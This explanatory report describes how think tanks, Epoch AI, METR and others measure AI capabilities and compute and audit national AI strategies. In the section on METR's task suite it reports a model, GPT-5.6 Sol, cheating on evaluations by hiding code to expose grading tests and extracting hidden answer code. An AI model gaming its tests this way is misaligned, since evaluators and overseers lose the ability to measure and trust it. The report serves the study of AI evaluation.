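# How think tanks and civil society groups track AI capabilities and audit national AI strategies

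## Why governments turn to outside organisations for facts about AI

Governments making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) rely partly on facts gathered by others. Think tanks, university centres and charities measure what AI systems can do, estimate how much computing power was used to develop them, and check whether ministries have kept their promises on AI. Their findings reach officials through reports, public databases, briefings and testimony to legislators.

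This work is of two kinds, capability tracking and strategy audits. Capability tracking means repeatedly measuring what AI systems can do and the resources developers use to build them. In a strategy audit, an outside body checks whether a government has done what its national AI strategy says, or whether the government meets some stated norm. A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for AI, which may be one document or a set of laws, executive orders and action plans.

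Trackers measure ability largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models so that their results can be compared. Much of the interest is in frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Trackers usually measure the resources behind a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train it.

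Groups that track AI capabilities study a technology found mostly inside companies, and their errors are mainly errors of measurement. Auditing a national AI strategy means studying a government through its statutes, budgets and agency web pages, and much of the dispute is over what counts as fulfilling a commitment. With enough staff and legal powers, a state could do most of its own capability tracking, but it cannot credibly be the only judge of its own strategy. National audit offices do some of this judging from inside the state.

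### The information gap

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, hold the records of how they trained them, and see how customers use them. They also release new systems faster than officials can commission a study. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic traced several policy problems to this gap between companies and governments. Their examples included facial recognition, which firms such as Clearview AI had spread widely while governments lacked the means to examine it, and deepfakes, which are realistic videos faked or altered with AI.

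These AI technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade, and researchers had published papers and benchmark scores on them throughout. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened panels of experts when a problem came up. Whittlestone and Clark thought this was too slow. It also works badly for unexpected developments, because someone has to notice a development before anyone can convene a panel on it.

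A good part of the gap in 2021 came from a failure to collect and read what was already public, and secrecy made it worse. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) used this case to argue that governments should not rely solely on outside providers for information about AI, because a private company had decided what the state could know about a leading model, whatever the merits of OpenAI's reasons.

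No one has yet established some of the facts that governments need. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that experts still disagreed about how much AI was raising productivity, how American and Chinese AI companies compared, and whether AI was making any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. No developer could settle these questions by opening its records, so someone has to design and run studies. Garfinkel added that government bodies are usually short of expertise and staff. GovAI exists to supply research and trained people, so he has an interest in stressing this shortage, but it is easy to check that the questions he listed are still open.

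### Measuring from inside government

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to close the gap themselves. They distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. A government might measure how well a face recognition product works for women with dark skin, then monitor it by repeating the test after every update.

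Whittlestone and Clark's best worked example was face recognition. Gender Shades, published in 2018 by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that performance varied with gender and skin type. IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Gender Shades had itself used a dataset and methods from earlier NIST work, so outside researchers also relied on government work. Whittlestone and Clark objected that both tests were snapshots, and wanted results to be produced continuously. They also wanted continuous data on research, including counts of papers by field and country, progress on benchmarks, and estimates of the compute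 behind published results.

Under this proposal, governments would choose the questions and run the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Universities and companies could take on contracts for work that needed deeper technical skill. Keeping the core work in-house would tie the results more closely to decisions and build up a group of officials able to advise other departments.

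Monitoring AI themselves would also make governments less dependent on outside projects that might stop. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked items and stowed them on shelves. Each round showed outsiders how well robots could do a task that mattered to industry. Amazon then ended the contest because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had been slower than the company hoped. They considered the country indexes that think tanks and universities publish similarly fragile. The makers of these indexes also lack the data that a government can obtain about its own country.

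The paper identified the most likely way for its plan to fail: a government might fund a measurement body that has no real connection to the officials who make decisions and produces numbers nobody asked for. It recommended starting with small pilot projects, each answering a policy need that a particular department already had.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark set a stricter limit by ruling out privileged access to companies' internal information. Officials would examine systems on the market with only the information an ordinary customer could expect. Under that rule, a state monitoring unit in 2023 would have known no more than any other customer about what went into GPT-4.

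They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that nobody was measuring, and surprised legislators would pass hurried, imprecise laws. Other groups would fill the information gap, most likely industry-funded bodies with narrow commercial aims. Outside organisations did fill much of the gap, but the better-known ones depend largely on charitable funding, which raises different questions about their independence.

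### What outsiders could see, and what they could not

Two years later the Ada Lovelace Institute put the same problem to the UK government, whose culture department supported the work through the state research funder, UK Research and Innovation. Elliot Jones, who wrote the paper, listed what a state might want to measure: inputs such as data, hardware, compute and energy; facts about each model and how its developer had tested it; numbers of users; documented accidents; and side effects such as carbon emissions and lost privacy.

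Jones then looked at who was already collecting any of this. Six of the trackers he described, as they stood in 2023, appear below.

| Tracker | Who ran it | Source of the data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, venture capitalists | The authors' own selection of the year's developments | Investors' point of view; yearly, so it dates quickly |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Existing datasets, published benchmark results, searches of 25 countries' parliamentary websites | Yearly, so it dates quickly |
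| Database of notable AI models | Epoch, a non-profit | Developers' publications, with estimates where they publish nothing | Misses unreleased and undocumented models |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | News and user reports, which editors screen | Leans towards conspicuous failures |
| Metaculus AI forecasts | Metaculus, a forecasting company | Pooled predictions from volunteers | Few forecasts on some questions; unclear expertise |
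| AI Watch | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Dashboards, case studies and a yearly index | Mainly European; no live data |

Most of these sources depend on what developers publish or what journalists notice. Epoch could estimate a missing compute figure from other clues, but a model that a company trained and never announced would not appear in its database. The AI Watch team concluded that policymakers cannot learn from benchmark scores alone what AI systems can do now or will do later, even though competition for higher scores had driven much of the recent progress. Scores can also be misleading when the training data includes test questions.

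A government can also require every developer to document compute and training data in one standard format, and require cloud companies to ask for that documentation before renting out machines. It can receive information privately that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Developers withhold some details because they judge them hazardous, and the Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that an elected government has a more legitimate claim to make that judgement.

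However, several of the existing regulatory instruments that the paper reviewed are expensive. One is the regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision. Designing one usually takes at least six months even in rich countries, and almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a UN-backed study had significantly underestimated the resources required. Major British ombudsman schemes, which investigate consumers' complaints, have budgets ranging from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million. Buying a ready-made dataset from a think tank, or downloading it free, looks attractive by comparison.

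Like Whittlestone and Clark, Jones recommended starting small. One pilot would set up a national register of AI harms that included incidents known to regulators but not to the press. He cited a survey in which 96% of 51 experts agreed that frontier developers should report safety incidents and near misses to the state. The experts already worked at frontier laboratories or on frontier AI governance, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in the wider industry. Another pilot would have the government ask developers to notify it before they began large training runs.

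The remaining pilot would gather regular data on compute. It rested on a claim Whittlestone and Clark had also made, that the more compute goes into a language model, the greater its potential effect on society, for good or ill. Both papers cite a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which measured how accurately language models predict text as compute, data and model size grow. The link to social impact is a reasonable inference that the two policy papers add to Kaplan's findings. Jones warned, however, that more efficient training or new model designs could make compute a poorer guide to capability.

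### State testing bodies and what they leave to others

The UK acted within months, announcing an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The United States set up a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside NIST. Both employ technical staff who test advanced models, chiefly for security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers have let them examine some models before public release, which goes beyond what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. The terms of this access vary, and outside evaluators seldom get similar terms.

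A government can test a model only if it knows the model exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, still calls for, at minimum, mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for whistleblowers. Without such rules, the paper warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew about it. The paper gives no example of this happening. The law has begun to change, and GovAI now plans to research how developers should comply with new requirements in California, New York and the European Union.

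These proposals have become more demanding. In 2021, the idea was for governments to read public sources properly. By 2023, it was to ask companies for more information and compel them to provide it where necessary, and by 2026 compulsory reporting was the minimum proposed. If governments get all the information proposed, they will rely less on outsiders for facts about domestic companies.

A domestic reporting law would still leave much for outside organisations to do. It would not reach laboratories in other countries, so governments would have to learn about foreign capabilities from their intelligence services and from what researchers can piece together from open sources. Officials, journalists and legislators also need figures they can quote in public, which rules out much of what companies disclose in confidence. Audits of national AI strategies would also stay with outsiders, almost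 by definition.

### The organisations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 and is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington, DC. It had two employees in December 2018 and employed 95 staff and 78 students in total over its first three years, including those who left. In July 2026 its *Our Team* page listed 56 people, seven of them non-resident or affiliated. CSET's studies typically start from a large body of documents, often in Chinese, that its translators and data scientists make searchable. According to its *Who We Are* page, it has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. For one study, described in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to find out which firms were working with the Chinese military. CSET's main readers are American national security officials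 and members of Congress, and its staff testified before committees of both houses in 2025.

The Ada Lovelace Institute works mostly on how AI affects people and public services in Britain. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set it up in 2018 with partners that included the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society, and still hosts it. The foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* page lists the public sector as a focus for 2025 to 2028. Its *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026) puts that year's spending on the institute at £2.9 million, out of £30.8 million for all the foundation's charitable work. The institute usually produces policy reports and briefings for UK ministers, officials and parliamentary committees. A 2025 briefing, *Learn fast and build things*, condensed more than 30 earlier reports on government use of AI and data.

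The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) audits governments more openly than the other organisations discussed here. It is an independent non-profit, incorporated in Washington, DC, and has been tax-exempt since December 2021. CAIDP lists 14 staff, including five teaching fellows and a fundraising consultant. It publishes *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, an annual index that rates countries' AI policies and practices, and trains people for careers in AI policy. It addresses national governments and international organisations, and it also campaigns. Its stated goals include supporting new legal frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, so the people who rate governments also have a declared view of what governments ought to do.

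GovAI dates its founding to about 2016. It developed in Oxford, moved its UK office to London in April 2025, and had its first full year as an independent organisation in 2025. It ended that year with 40 full-time staff, including visiting researchers, and spent $11.9 million over the year. It publishes research papers, including work on how to turn a test of a model's biological knowledge into an estimate of the risk of an attack. Officials in the UK, the EU and the United States read its work, as do AI companies, which ask its researchers to comment on their safety policies. GovAI also trains people, some of whom have gone on to work at the AI Security Institute and at developers such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its board includes Helen Toner, who runs CSET.

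Epoch AI, the non-profit behind the model database in the table, maintains public data on models and compute. It also offers custom research to clients, according to its page *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It reports the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) produces the AI Index, which draws some of its data from other trackers, including CSET.

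## Measuring what AI models can do

A trend line for AI ability depends on a chosen set of tasks and a rule for marking them. Academics write many of these benchmarks, and AI developers and non-profits such as Epoch AI write others. Most of them prefer questions with one definite answer, because software can then mark thousands of attempts cheaply. As a result, the best-measured abilities are in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

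### Scoring a single benchmark

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the usable range is rarely the full 0 to 100%. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will score about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Testers also choose the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, and whether the model may search the web or run code. They often wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that passes it the task, gives it tools and feeds the results back. Two teams that choose differently can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions.

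Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and these leaks are hard to spot. Test authors can keep their questions private, but then outsiders have to trust the authors' marking.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, written by professional mathematicians, with answers checked by software. In July 2025 Epoch added its hardest set, Tier 4, which has 50 problems. According to Epoch's data notes, archived by Our World in Data, Epoch published two of them as examples and kept 48 private, and its scores normally count only the private ones. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions.

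| Model | When | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | Later in 2025 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | 38% | Original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The GPT-5 Pro result shows how much luck there is in a small benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of the model, one in OpenAI's web app and one in the testers' own scaffold. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run, but not the same six, and it solved eight (17%) in at least one run. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so a gap of four or five points between two models may mean very little.

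Epoch AI checks for leaks by comparing a model's scores on the problems OpenAI has seen with its scores on those it has not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared Tier 4 problems and 55% of the held-out ones. If OpenAI had trained the model on the shared problems, it should have done better on those. It did do better on the shared problems in the easier Tiers 1–3, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check gives no sign of a leak, though with only 28 shared and 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, it would only catch a large one there.

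The answer key was a bigger problem. Epoch audited the whole benchmark and found small but critical errors in 42% of the original problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June 2026 with 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). All models' scores rose, and their ranking stayed broadly the same. The early and late rows of the table therefore come from somewhat different tests. The corrections can explain only part of a rise of more than 90 points, but they make its exact speed uncertain.

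In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved. Tier 4 had lasted 14 months before Epoch declared it saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score to 98% and also calls the tier saturated.

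A benchmark also can't distinguish between models that are too weak to solve any of its problems. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Each benchmark covers a limited range of ability, and AI has been progressing through these ranges in a year or two, sometimes in months. Tracking longer trends therefore requires combining several benchmarks.

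### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Exam boards have a similar difficulty when they compare pupils who sat different papers. They can do it if enough pupils sat more than one paper, using a family of statistical methods called item response theory. Ho and colleagues, three of them at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to AI models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

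score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope a depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they range from easy to very hard, a is small and scores rise slowly as models improve. If they are all about equally hard, a is large and scores rise quickly once models reach that level.

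The data came from Epoch's own tests and scores others had published. After dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, the researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then looked for the values of C, D and a that best reproduced all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit.

The equation alone does not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about short sentences. A capability of 0 therefore means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande. Epoch uses the same method, with rescaled numbers and continually updated data,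 for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

On the paper's scale, GPT-4, as released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The equation predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, it predicts 38% and 63%. The same difference in capability produces a smaller gap on WinoGrande because both scores are near the maximum.

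Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at that pace.

The main weakness is that the method gives each model a single number, although models are better at some things than others. The errors in the fit have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming at different skills. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because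 nearly all the scores on them are close to zero. The outside scores mostly come from testers who used different scaffolds.

People have begun to use the index to judge whether progress is speeding up. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Using ECI scores, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to the research.

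"Twice as fast" makes sense only if a unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius are equal units in this sense, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has them, so claims about the size of a leap may describe the measure more than the AI. The objection applies to the ECI. Its equation reproduces scores fairly well, but a stretched version of the scale, paired with a different curve, could reproduce them too. Stretching the scale would keep the models in the same order but could make a claim about their rate of improvement false.

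Epoch AI has found that AI progress accelerated on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. Developers have focused heavily on these fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best when a computer can check them. Another benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable speed-up, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to check.

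### Time horizons

An ECI score has no meaning outside the index, whereas METR uses a unit anyone understands, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR begins by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes. The original 170 came from two existing sets of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a group of new short ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228.

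METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside analysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure.

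METR then tests the model. Its staff try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before launching six independent runs on every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers check the results for cheating. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a curve of success against task length. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the equation is:

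ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The right-hand side falls by β each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates α and β separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7. Its odds of success on a 60-minute task are 1 to 1. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by e^(−0.7), almost exactly a half, so the odds are about 1 to 2 on a two-hour task and about 1 to 4 on a four-hour task, a success rate of 20%. Each halving of task length roughly doubles the odds, to about 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, a success rate of 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

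When models succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so the figure does not measure how long an AI can work on its own. It also does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

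METR draws the trend by plotting each model's horizon against its release date, which the earlier fits don't use. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, but both fit the data up to March 2025 much worse than steady doubling did.

The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new suite was an improvement, but it had no rigid rule for choosing the added tasks and acknowledged that they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

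Changing the software around the model mattered less. METR moved from its own testing platform, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's platform, Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks with both. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Across all the tasks, only o3 and GPT-4o had a statistically significant difference, and both did better on Vivaria.

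Epoch's scale and METR's agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes, and found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale then becomes a horizon that doubles about every four months. The same progress makes a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other, so the shape of a curve is poor evidence that AI itself is improving exponentially.

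### The ceiling of METR's task suite

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. It repeatedly draws random samples of its task groups, tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that holds 95% of the answers. The website Metavert, in *METR Benchmarking*, copied these figures from METR's data file on 6 October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
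|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The last row has by far the widest interval. To find out where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too long for it, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

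Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

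METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not get a robust measurement of its time horizon from the task suite. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

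Longer tasks are slow to build. One reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that new tasks are hard to design in quantity, especially when people have to spend days completing them, and that METR's incomplete set had already taken several researcher-years.

METR published an updated suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. This is consistent with the earlier figures, since at that rate Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February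 would grow to about 46 hours by September. Both the February figure and the new one are uncertain, however, because the first had a very wide interval and the new suite also relies on estimated times for its long tasks.

The update also included open-ended work, where the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another exercise, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Success in these exercises depends on someone's opinion, so the results are less exact than a time horizon, but they are closer to what a research manager would want to know.

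### Disputes over time horizons

Much of the criticism concerns the choice of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that software could score every task in the original suite, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. It also objects that the time a task takes a person can be a bad guide to how hard it is for an AI. AI models fail some spatial and everyday physics puzzles that people solve in moments, yet can quickly do some jobs that would take a person extremely long.

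METR accepts that a two-hour horizon on its suite does not mean that AI can do any two-hour intellectual task. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is better support for the trend than for any single horizon. A minister who reads that AI has "a horizon of one week" still needs to know which field the tasks came from.

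Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They fitted a curve relating time to difficulty, and it predicted results left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did. The curve was close to that line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step. This mainly affects the period after GPT-4, when horizons were passing through that range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

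The human timings are a separate source of error. METR says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires lack the background that someone in the job would have. It suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in these times, rather than treating them as exact, widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

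The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that makes all the tasks look 40% too short shifts the whole line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error because only METR has the data.

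METR accepts most of the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. They are much "cleaner" than ordinary jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues had already found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that AI performance was substantially lower when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Epoch AI got similar results when it tried models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

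Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons and extrapolate the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam found that, at the 80% success level, their figures were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's data. The figures he compares cover different tasks, so the ratios partly reflect that difference. The comparison is still a strong reason not to treat a converted benchmark score as a forecast of how much work a company can hand over. His criticism applies more to these extrapolations than to the horizons METR measures directly.

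Anyone deciding how much work to delegate to a model might want a success rate higher than 50%, or even 80%. METR decided against publishing a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to look similar. But in the table above, the 50% horizon grew about 2.4-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. The intervals are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

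### The AI Index as a yearly compilation

Few officials follow these arguments in detail. Many will see the results in a yearly digest, and the best known is the AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, came out in April and has nine chapters, ranging from research and technical performance to education and public opinion. Its compilers mostly reuse other people's figures, so any error in an original test carries over into the report.

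The technical performance chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* describes rapid gains in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics in 2025, but cautions that evaluations "are being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure" and that doubts about benchmark reliability are growing.

The same chapter concludes from those benchmarks that the gap between the top models is shrinking, that it has almost closed between the best American and Chinese models, and that companies now have to compete on cost, reliability and usefulness. Some of that narrowing could come from the tests, because scores bunch together on saturated benchmarks, as the WinoGrande example shows. Ho and colleagues' scale is less affected by this problem, and it also placed the leading models only a few months apart in late 2025. But the companies they named in that group were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so their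 result provides little evidence about Chinese models.

The comparisons went out of date quickly. Two months after publication, Epoch had corrected FrontierMath and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4; after five months the tier was saturated. METR had meanwhile declared its own suite unreliable above 16 hours and then replaced it. By November, the ECI was led by Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither of which existed when the Index went to press. Trackers that update during the year also have gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and the August 2026 version still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

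## Tracking the computing power, research and public projects behind AI

Benchmarks measure existing models. To get some idea of what is coming and who could build it, trackers look at the computing power, research and public money that go into AI. Developers and governments disclose only part of this information, so trackers have to estimate the rest or do without it.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

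Training a language model is mostly arithmetic on its parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

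training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. The formula is easy to use if the developer has published both numbers, but the leading companies mostly no longer do. The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. At 30% utilisation it would be 2.3 × 10^25, and at 50%, 3.9 × 10^25. Even an outsider who knows the chips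 and the dates exactly, which is rare, would still have this uncertainty about the total.

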